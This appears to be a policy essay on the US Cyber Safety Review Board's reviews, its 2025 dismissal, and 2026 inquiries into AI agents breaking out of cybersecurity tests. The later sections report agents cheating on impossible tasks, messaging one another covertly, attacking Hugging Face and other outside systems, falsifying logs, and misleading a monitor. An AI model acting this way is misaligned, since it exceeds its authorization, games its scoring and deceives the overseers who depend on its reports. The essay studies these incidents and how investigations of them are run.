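A review of the SolarWinds campaign would have tested this severely. Russian intelligence had broken into SolarWinds, an American software company, and used malicious code and a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal information from the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health and the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. A government defense system had failed to detect the hackers. Wheeler and Shostack's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* (2023) cites reporting by the journalist Kim Zetter that the Justice Department had detected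 the hack six months before the first public disclosure. The Justice Department and CISA, which helps defend civilian agencies' networks, had seats on the Board, as did Walden, a Microsoft lawyer, when the Board started work.

### Why DHS passed over SolarWinds

In 2021, President Biden ordered the Board to review SolarWinds first. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, assigned it Log4j instead, and Silvers said that the White House agreed. In the January 2024 draft of its FAQ, CISA acknowledged an "initial expectation" that the first review would cover "a different incident". This wording understated the President's order, and CISA removed it from the February version.

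DHS gave several reasons for the change. Silvers said Log4j was the more pressing subject and that others had already "closely studied" SolarWinds. DHS also argued that the order's 90-day deadline was "unachievable".

Log4j was a reasonable choice in February 2022, when the flaw was two months old and organizations were still searching for vulnerable copies. But the urgency of Log4j does not explain why DHS chose Lapsus$ in December 2022, after the Log4j review had ended. Greene notes that Lapsus$ was also well known to industry and the subject of many publications. DHS therefore did not consistently apply its objection to well-studied incidents. The deadline is also a poor excuse for not reviewing SolarWinds, because the Board missed it on Log4j too and nobody treated that report as invalid.

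GAO, Congress's audit agency, checked how agencies had carried out the order. Its draft report found that the Board had not reviewed SolarWinds as the president had asked, and GAO recommended that DHS direct the Board to do so. DHS replied that earlier research and the Log4j report's references to SolarWinds had met the order's "intent", and that a new review would be "duplicative of prior work and an imprudent use of resources".

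GAO then changed its finding to "fully implemented", accepting the Log4j report and a secret 2021 review by the White House's National Security Council in place of a Board review. GAO had not seen the secret review but had interviewed people who worked on it. The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, according to ProPublica.

GAO's first answer was right. Officials may have had good reasons to abandon the SolarWinds review, but they could have said so and asked the president to amend the order. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a secret report could not replace a detailed public account. GAO had published its own SolarWinds study in 2022, but it covered the effects on the federal government, and GAO had not spoken to Microsoft for it.

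Wyden suspected that DHS avoided SolarWinds because a review would have exposed serious government negligence. Herr offered the Senate the same explanation and another possible one, that the Board could not have obtained the evidence without subpoena power. He called both explanations speculative. Security researcher Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler, a security executive who later testified alongside Herr, described a belief in Washington in 2021 and 2022 that intelligence agencies already knew "everything we needed to know about Solarwinds". They also saw a reluctance to blame a single company.

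The president ordered a review of SolarWinds, but DHS assigned the Board other cases and the Board never carried it out. Nobody has produced evidence that officials were protecting themselves. But the people choosing the cases worked for the department whose defenses the Board would have examined, so even an honest decision was bound to look suspicious.

### Would a review have stopped the Microsoft hack?

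Wyden repeatedly asked CISA and DHS for a SolarWinds review, without success. In a July 2023 letter, he argued that a review would "quite likely" have revealed Microsoft's poor handling of encryption keys, and that the government might then have prevented that summer's break-in. ProPublica's investigation added to the case for a review by reporting a whistleblower's claim that Microsoft had known for years about the flaw the Russian hackers used and had refused to fix it. Microsoft did not dispute this account. The government had not identified or interviewed the whistleblower for any of its SolarWinds reports.

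DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the weaknesses behind the 2023 hack. But Microsoft's identity systems were at the center of the 2023 case, and Herr told the senators that abuse of those systems had also played a massive role in the SolarWinds campaign.

The dates do not rule out Wyden's argument. Microsoft suspects that the Chinese hackers stole its signing key in 2021, before the Board began work, but they could use the key only while Microsoft accepted it. If a 2022 review had led Microsoft to retire its old keys, the hackers could not have used this one in May 2023.

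The Board's other reviews suggest that a SolarWinds review would have had a real but modest chance of preventing the later hack. The Board would have had to ask about consumer signing keys while investigating a different flaw, and Microsoft would have had to answer candidly and act within months. The Log4j review does not inspire much confidence, since the Board did not find out why people had ignored earlier warnings about the feature behind that flaw. The Microsoft review is more encouraging, because the Board compared several cloud companies' defenses and found that Microsoft lacked controls its rivals used. A similar comparison in 2022 might have exposed the old keys.

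The review would have been worthwhile even without that chance, because it could have given the public an account of what Microsoft and the government knew about the SolarWinds campaign and when they knew it.

### Who should sit on the Board?

Wheeler wanted to replace the part-time members with full-time, paid ones in an independent agency. She told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that independence was hard to imagine when every member also had responsibilities to another organization. If part-time members stayed, she thought the board should at least exclude anyone who could profit from an investigation of a competitor. She also wanted more technical experts alongside the many officials.

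Silvers replied that a new agency would be "exceedingly expensive", take many years to build and draw scarce experts away from other government work. It would certainly cost more than the Board. Wheeler and Shostack compared the Board's 2023 budget of $2.8 million with the NTSB's $153 million. But Silvers's argument applies to a complete copy of the NTSB, and a handful of full-time members would have cost far less.

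In the meantime, Wheeler and Shostack suggested investigating older incidents, such as the 2015 theft of background-check forms on 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office and the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax. Lawsuits and confidentiality agreements over these incidents would mostly have ended, and members would have had few remaining conflicts of interest. This was a practical way to use the existing Board, though some officials from 2015 were probably still in government and would have disliked the attention.

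Herr objected to removing every possible conflict of interest. He told the senators that a board with no conflicts would be "so disconnected from these systems" that its work would be nearly meaningless. People who know how a large cloud service works have usually worked for a company that runs one. Investigators of AI agent incidents would have an even smaller pool to draw on, because few companies train the most capable models.

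Half the members of his proposed board would be full-time and half part-time, and a substitute with similar expertise would replace any member who had to withdraw. The president would appoint a full-time chair, who could break ties. Members could decide separately whether to recuse themselves from the vote to open a case, the investigation and the recommendations, because each stage might raise a different conflict. The Board would have to publish its rules for these procedures.

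This is the best of the proposals. It accepts that experts will have some conflicts of interest, but does not leave the Board short of people when they arise. The charter already let CISA's director invite extra members for a particular case. However, Greene, who advised the chair on the Microsoft review, wrote that the Board could not easily add voting members, and wanted it to have that power. Under Herr's scheme, an independent official would have to pick the substitutes, because otherwise an agency could influence a case by choosing who judged it.

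John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council focused on how board members were chosen. The council's member companies disagreed about industry's role. Some thought security firms' view of attacks around the world was too valuable to lose, while others feared bias if only a handful of companies had seats. Miller asked for objective criteria and a transparent selection process. He preferred to have these set out in a law, because Congress would hold hearings on a bill, while the drafting of an executive order was more of a "black box". Transparency would help the public spot a poor appointment, but a Google executive chosen by a transparent process would still have to withdraw from a review of Microsoft.

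In October 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended keeping the eligibility rules for its private-sector members unchanged. It reported that 15 members was the right number and that the cybersecurity community was generally impressed by their seniority. The Board was assessing its own membership, and it did so before the first voluntary recusals. DHS kept the arrangement after the Microsoft review, reappointing Adkins as deputy chair in May 2024.

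### Who should choose the cases?

Herr told the senators that freedom to conduct an investigation was separate from freedom to choose one. The Board had considerable freedom to conduct its investigations. Under the charter, CISA's director had to pass on the Board's reports unaltered, and members who disagreed could attach a minority report. CISA still had some influence, because an official appointed by its director approved the agenda for each meeting and could recommend removing a member at any time.

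In 2022 the Board asked for protection from interference, including by CISA, in how it carried out its reviews, but it was content to let senior officials keep choosing the subjects.

Wheeler (2024) complained in her written testimony that the selection process seemed to favor "only noncontroversial topics". The Microsoft case is strong evidence against this, since DHS had the Board investigate a powerful company and published a harsh report. But the government was mainly a victim in that case. In a SolarWinds review, the Board would have had to ask much harder questions about the government's own defenses.

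Herr thought the Board should eventually leave DHS, as the NTSB had left the Department of Transportation. He argued that a review of a break-in at a civilian agency has to consider whether CISA did its job, just as the NTSB had to consider the Federal Aviation Administration's part in crashes when both belonged to the same department. Greene, who led the drafting of the 2021 order, wrote in 2025 that failing to make the Board independent of CISA and other agencies, and to make that independence visible, was "perhaps the biggest mistake we made".

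Moving the Board would not be enough if officials could still block its cases. Under the two-thirds rule in DHS's 2023 draft law, a board of eight officials and seven outsiders, all voting, would have needed the support of at least three officials to open a review of SolarWinds.

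## The dismissal of the members and the vacant Board, January 2025 to late 2026

In December 2024 the Board opened its fourth review, of a Chinese spying campaign inside American phone companies. About six weeks later DHS dismissed all the members, and nobody finished the review. The seats were still empty in November 2026, when Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages within six days.

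### The Salt Typhoon review

The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, broke into Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile, Lumen and other carriers, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*. They got into the equipment that carriers use to wiretap phones for the authorities. They also obtained call records and private communications of government officials and members of both 2024 presidential campaigns. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) cites reports that they had a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. China could have used the list to work out which of its spies the United States had identified.

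In October 2024 the White House formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group to manage the response to the Salt Typhoon hack, which made a review mandatory under President Biden's order. The Board held its first meeting on the case on December 6. Jen Easterly, CISA's director, said most of the participating agencies were still dealing with the hack, according to The Record's *Cyber incident board's Salt Typhoon review to begin within days*. She expected recommendations in the spring or summer of 2025 and did not think the change of administration would disrupt the work.

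The Record's *Cooperate with Salt Typhoon probe, House chairman tells telecoms* reported that the hackers were still inside the networks at that point and that officials did not know how they had first got in. Representative Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, urged the telecoms to cooperate and promised a hearing on the Board's findings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the number of American companies known to be affected rose from eight to nine.

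Greene, who was a Board member for this review, later argued that the Board should not start a review while an incident is still going on. Investigators take up the time of people who are trying to get the hackers out, and companies may share less during the emergency if they fear an inquiry. He thought the case otherwise deserved a review. The problem was that the executive order used the same event to start both the emergency response and the review. It would have been better to have the companies preserve their records at once and hold most of the interviews after the hackers had gone.

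The Board had worked on the case for 45 days when its members were dismissed. The Log4j review, which was easier, had taken three times as long.

### The memo of January 20

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman immediately ended "all current memberships on advisory committees within DHS". He cited the department's commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and putting national security first, and told the outgoing members they were welcome to reapply, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against 'misuse of resources'* (2025).

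The memo did not mention the Board by name. Chris Krebs, the former CISA director whom Trump had fired in 2020 for saying that year's election was secure, had resigned from the Board two days earlier.

Saving money is a weak explanation, since the Board cost so little. DHS soon offered another through an unnamed senior official, who told TechTarget that the department would no longer tolerate any committee that "pushes agendas that attempt to undermine its national security mission" or the president's program. The statement sounds like a complaint about loyalty, but it covered every DHS committee, including those advising on boating safety and customs fees. The Salt Typhoon review was probably caught up in a general purge rather than targeted.

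Most of the Board's past and present members declined to comment or did not answer TechTarget. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), Steven Bellovin, the Columbia computer scientist, called the decision dangerous and "based solely on politics". Bellovin had joined a DHS science committee under President George W. Bush and stayed into President Obama's second term. The department had appointed one of his colleagues there even though he had described himself as a "liberal Democrat" on a voluntary form about political affiliation. Bellovin thought that dismissing everyone would produce committees that told the administration what it wanted to hear.

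Brian Harrell, a DHS cybersecurity official in Trump's first term, defended the memo, telling Defense One that such dismissals were common with any new administration and that reducing risks quickly required "ideological synergies". Green, who six weeks earlier had urged companies to help the Board, also defended the memo, saying the new leadership should have the chance to appoint its own members, change the Board's structure or decide whether it was the best way to examine intrusions.

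The dismissals had a precedent. Under President Biden, Secretary Mayorkas dismissed the members of the Homeland Security Advisory Council and then appointed new ones, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS Secretary renews Homeland Security Advisory Council*. But that council gives the secretary general advice, and a new secretary can reasonably want different advisers. The Board, by contrast, was in the middle of an investigation. In a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025), Senator Gary Peters accepted that every president has a right to his own advisers but objected that DHS had nobody ready to take over.

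### Why it was legally easy

DHS did not need anyone's permission to dismiss the members. The Board's legal basis was an executive order, a charter and a section of Title 6 of the U.S. Code that lets the secretary create advisory committees and appoint their members. The section does not give members fixed terms or protect them from removal.

The members might have lost their seats even if Congress had created the Board by statute. Peters attached a list of DHS committees to his letter. Congress had created most of them by statute, and the memo dismissed their members too. In the same week, the White House told the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines government surveillance programs, to resign or face dismissal. Members of that board have six-year terms and need Senate confirmation, but Trump removed the Democrats, which left one member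 and no quorum.

The privacy board had already begun studying a surveillance law that was due to expire, and Brookings notes that the board's staff could still publish a report on it, though not in the board's name. The Cyber Safety Review Board borrowed its staff from CISA, so it had none of its own who could do the same. Once an investigation has started, permanent investigators may protect it better than secure terms for the members.

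The administration left President Biden's order in force, although it repealed others on cybersecurity. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished eight committees, including one on the safety and security of AI, but not the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Board's 2023 charter would have needed a written extension by the end of 2025, but the order would require the secretary to have such a board even without the extension. The order's rule on mandatory reviews also remains in force, although the Board has no members to carry out a review.

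### What was lost

The public never got the Board's account of how Salt Typhoon entered the phone networks or why the companies failed to keep it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Congressional Oversight on Salt Typhoon* found that, apart from the Board's unfinished review, the administration had led no concerted effort to understand what happened. AT&T and Verizon announced in January 2025 that they had removed the hackers from their networks, but that does not show whether other carriers had the same weaknesses.

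The Board also lost its members' experience. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* reports that, according to one of the dismissed members, the Board had taken a few years to settle on an investigation process. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected any new members to have to start the Salt Typhoon review from scratch. They would have notes of the interviews, but in her experience only someone who had been in the room could turn those notes into a report.

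Her point also shows that the Board's investigations relied too much on its members' memories. Even if nobody had dismissed the members, some of that knowledge could have been lost, because senior people with other jobs often move on. Full transcripts and a written record of the facts, kept separate from the analysis, would have let successors continue more of the work. Those records would not have replaced the judgment of people who had run three reviews, or the trust they had built with companies that had no obligation to talk.

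### Attempts to restore or change the Board

Troy Edgar, the nominee for deputy secretary of homeland security, told senators in February 2025 that DHS planned to reinstate the Board "at the right time", according to MeriTalk. In April Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, complained that the dismissals had left the government's Salt Typhoon inquiry in limbo (Nextgov/FCW's *Salt Typhoon hacks 'a wake up call' to secure telecom services* (2025)).

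At the end of May, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Ron Wyden, Richard Blumenthal and Elissa Slotkin wrote to Secretary Kristi Noem, asking her to reinstate the Board immediately (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). They also called for a root-cause analysis of each successful break-in at a phone company. They credited the Board with a review of SolarWinds that it never carried out, even though Wyden had spent years demanding one.

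Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who then chaired the House cybersecurity subcommittee, wanted DHS to reform the Board before appointing new members. In a letter described in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board's Efficacy* (2025), he argued that part-time members from industry could not be independent. Companies deal with CISA constantly, so an executive might court its director for a seat and then investigate a competitor. Garbarino asked DHS to consider full-time members and to publish its criteria for choosing cases. He opposed giving the Board subpoena power while these conflicts of interest remained.

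The Salt Typhoon review would have been a good test of Garbarino's concern about industry's role. Verizon was one of the victims, and one of its executives, Chris Novak, had taken part in the Microsoft review. But DHS could have reconsidered that role without leaving the Board empty, by appointing full-time officials to finish the review in the meantime.

Greene, writing in September 2025, also wanted published criteria. He would have the Board investigate only specific incidents with serious, widespread effects that nobody else was examining properly, and only where a report was likely to improve security. He did not mind if the Board had nothing to investigate for long periods, but saw that this would be awkward for its staff. He suggested copying the NTSB, whose employees track recommendations, analyze trends and give safety training between accidents. That would also have made somebody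 responsible for following up the Board's advice.

By then the administration had a detailed list of improvements from one of the Board's designers and a broadly compatible list from a senior Republican. More than a year later, it still had not announced any new members.

### Four outages in November 2026

Starting on November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service was unreliable worldwide for most of a day. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026), a Newsweek report, gives the company's preliminary explanation. A fix that Microsoft had installed on its gateway servers in July contained a hidden defect. The defect caused trouble when traffic surged while nearly 14% of capacity was offline for an unrelated reason, and at the worst point more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect, partly because they concentrated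 on weaker hardware.

On Friday afternoon, network instability spread across 17 of the FAA's 22 centers for controlling aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures nationwide. Airlines and other operators then canceled about 12,500 flights, though the FAA said the stoppage did not directly cause all of them. The agency's early findings pointed to two sites that had flooded the network with data. The contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of them, in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers and paused further installations.

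Less is public about the other two failures. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking at several major banks, and the NSA's classified internal network went offline during what the agency described as routine maintenance.

Officials linked none of the outages to hackers. *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems* (Starks, 2026) reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said no cyberattack had grounded flights. Microsoft also ruled out AI tools as a cause of its outage. However, each explanation came from the organization that had failed, and Hanson found that no federal agency had published an account of the four outages together. The FAA was investigating alongside L3Harris, whose own work was in question. The NTSB would not have let such a contractor help decide the cause.

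Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former DHS official, asked where the Board was in *Quo iisti CSRB?* (roughly, "Where did you go?") (Rosenzweig, 2026). He called the explanations for the outages "self-serving" but "perhaps accurate", and wanted an independent body to check them. He also wanted to know whether the outages were connected, and whether AI had contributed by exposing so many flaws that organizations were rushing to patch them. Senator Warner already thought the evidence pointed to rushed patching.

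Rosenzweig had reason to want an independent check of Microsoft's explanation, because its 2023 post about the stolen key was mistaken. Testing the patching theory would also require comparing the cases. Microsoft's defect dated from July, the FAA's trouble arose during router work and the NSA was doing maintenance, so the failures had different immediate causes. An investigator would want to know whether all three jobs were part of hurried security work, and whether anyone had cut testing short to finish them. Neither point is covered in the published explanations.

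A full Board might not have answered it either. The Board had never reviewed an accidental outage, though its order allowed it to, and the NSA's network was outside its remit. But it could have compared Microsoft, the FAA and JPMorgan Chase if officials had asked and the companies had cooperated.

Few officials were in place to ask. PBS News reported in *Mounting tech disruptions raise concerns about U.S. cybersecurity* (2026) that CISA had gone without a permanent director since January 2025 and that Trump replaced the country's top cybersecurity official after the outages. Rosenzweig concluded that the country would never get a review of the outages. That may be too pessimistic, since the secretary could still appoint members under the existing order, and two House members had just introduced a bill to create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and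 AI review board*, 2026). But companies will delete more logs the longer a review is delayed, and the Board had already seen in the Microsoft case how much evidence an investigation can lose that way.

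## AI agents enter outside systems and their developers investigate, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that its Claude models had also broken into real organizations. By the end of September, Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases, and OpenAI had apologized to Australia for another. The Board had no members, so it could not investigate. The developers did most of the investigating, and victims, outside evaluators and government agencies did some.

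### What OpenAI's agents were doing

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. The agents could install software through an internal server but had no direct access to the internet.

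Many of the tasks were impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the test's creators estimate nobody could get into 30% to 40% of the target programs through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages on the internal server, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents got onto the internet, and from July 11 about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the others find a way to cheat.

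Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a detection system that uses AI to sort security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company stopped the attack and used its own AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

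Accounts differ on when OpenAI learned of the attack. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but gave no date. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the company did not know until Hugging Face published its disclosure. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI's staff had seen something odd without connecting it to Hugging Face. OpenAI also wrote that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies' teams made contact. An investigator who could read OpenAI's security alerts and internal messages from that week could probably settle the question in a day.

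### METR's six days at OpenAI

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, study the agents' behavior. The three planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI decided that the inquiry would cover June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions. The first six covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had worked together or hidden what they did. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. METR had previously proposed that investigators of such incidents also ask how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have behaved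 worse in other circumstances. The agreement excluded all three questions, as well as the performance of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the quality of the company's own investigation.

Within those limits, the investigators had good access. They obtained about 1,300 of the agents' activity logs, including chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts), and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and depended on the company to supply what they requested. OpenAI first gave them about 285 logs that it had selected, then a much fuller set after the investigators pointed out gaps. By tracing a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, METR estimated that the final set contained a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. METR could not question the model behind most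 of the attack, an internal prototype that OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these agents made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing, and could have misled the investigators without getting caught, though it noticed no instance of lying. The investigators could not have finished in six days without this help, but their findings are less certain than the precise figures make them seem.

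The inquiry still corrected the public account. OpenAI had said in July that its models were after the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had set up no such check. Storing the solutions more securely would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking. METR also found that agents had experimented with falsifying their own activity logs. About 7% of the logs contained false entries, all apparently small tests.

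OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR was free to describe the general terms of the engagement. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype, and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledged that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this had affected its "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for its candor, but an investigator who needs the company's goodwill to be invited again is in a weak position to write anything damaging.

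### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released its account in stages. Its July 21 post gave preliminary findings. A week later, according to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report that OpenAI had contributed to, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post. OpenAI executives gave more details in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. The company published its full technical report on August 26, the same day METR published its report.

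The talk revealed that OpenAI had an earlier warning. It discovered its agents' messages in early July and, after an internal security incident on July 4, took away their ability to post them, according to Fortune (2026). The agents found another way to communicate, and within days some were attacking Hugging Face. According to METR's report, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

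OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists among the causes difficult tasks that gave agents no safe way to stop, and training in which models had learned to game their scores. In the technical report, OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. It promises stronger network protections, more monitoring of chains of thought and a more centralized process for responding to incidents. The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on what the agents did in the various networks, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. METR had not seen the technical report in advance, and the agreement did not cover checking its claims.

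Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, was still writing about what OpenAI had not disclosed. The key question for preventing a repeat is what OpenAI's staff knew after July 4 and why they judged it safe to start another large test a few days later. METR's seven questions did not cover that decision, or whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. OpenAI said in July that its models had used login details they found in public to get into accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it had seen no wider damage there.

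### Anthropic changes its mind

Anthropic began checking its own security tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, and it published its findings on July 30. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the agents were doing practice exercises against fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises, had misunderstood each other.

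Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used login details from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had been able to contact two of the three victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

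Anthropic initially judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that they resulted mostly from the test setup rather than the models' own tendencies. It listed ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's and noted that its most recent model had stopped on its own.

On September 9 Anthropic withdrew much of this. For its second report, it examined the models' chains of thought, asked them follow-up questions and studied their internal activity. Its researchers also restarted the models from partway through the original logs, sometimes changing the evidence they saw to test whether they would act differently. The researchers concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, by continuing with a task even when this could cause harm.

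Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. Clearer signs that the targets were real did little to change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop now looked like luck. Anthropic admitted that its claims about what its models believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what the models said.

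Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to conceal evidence of their actions, cooperate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. The evidence is stronger on what the models did than on how honestly they explained it. When researchers later questioned Mythos 5, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answer. The study of its internal activity gave weak evidence that its statements did not always match that activity. Its reasoning also led one of Anthropic's automated monitors to conclude that the attack was only a simulation. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause in the model's training.

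In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Anthropic missed this incident in its July search and found the relevant logs in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then scanned 481 million logs and found no other incident as serious. Preparing for an outside inquiry had therefore improved the evidence before the inquiry began. Anthropic had not yet studied the January incident in the same depth as the others when it published its assessment.

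Its agreement with METR for an independent investigation was broader than OpenAI's had been. It ran for eight weeks with an option to extend, covered logs from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information.

### Meta, Google and the British testers

CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems. With OpenAI and Anthropic, that made four developers whose agents had got out of tests and into outside systems. The industry may share a weakness in how it isolates its tests, but no developer can establish that from its own logs. An investigation that compared the developers, as the Board compared cloud companies after the Microsoft intrusion,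 could establish it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also reported an incident. On August 4 it said that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the institute had run the test, it could report the incident without waiting for the developer to come forward. But it had also designed the test, so it had a reputation to protect, just as a company would. Explaining how training had produced the behavior would still require Anthropic's help.

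### The Services Australia breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. Its task was to research medical spending, and when it failed to get non-public data from another government body, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the following dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

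| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox where members of the public report security flaws |
| September 11 | Services Australia's security staff see the email during a daily check |
| September 15 | Services Australia confirms the flaw |

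OpenAI therefore took 83 days after the breach to tell the agency, the last 29 of them after its security team had written up the incident. During those 29 days the company published its technical report on Hugging Face. The Australian government was also slow. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email.

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, personal information or login details, and offered to provide supporting evidence. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, and said it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on October 6, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild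 trust* (2026).

The Australian government ordered a rapid review, which the prime minister's department (PM&C) carried out with several other agencies, including Services Australia itself. The title of PM&C's *Terms of Reference* describes the subject as the government's own "arrangements" for such an incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that on November 10 the government accepted and released all 18 recommendations but withheld the findings. The public learned most of the dates above only because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for the correspondence.

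### Who controlled each inquiry

| Inquiry | Who set the scope | Who saw the logs | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of its own tests | Anthropic | Anthropic, working with Irregular | Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The investigators, using sets of logs that OpenAI assembled | METR wrote the report, and OpenAI could remove non-public information |
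| Hugging Face's investigation | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, using records from its own systems | Hugging Face, with contributions from OpenAI |
| UK AI Security Institute's report on its own test | The institute | The institute, which ran the test | The institute |

Hugging Face had no obligations to OpenAI, so it could publish its findings more freely than the other investigators. It described the attack in detail but could not identify the attacker or determine why the agents had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Most victims would learn less, because few have an AI company's security staff. The organizations that Anthropic contacted had not known there was anything to investigate.

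Invited evaluators see much more, but the developer decides how much of it they can disclose. Two other METR reviews from that autumn, neither about the break-ins, show how much this can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic did not use the veto and removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was written under newer terms. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still disclose the removal and give its main conclusions, so readers can give those conclusions less weight, though they cannot check them.

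### Should developers investigate themselves?

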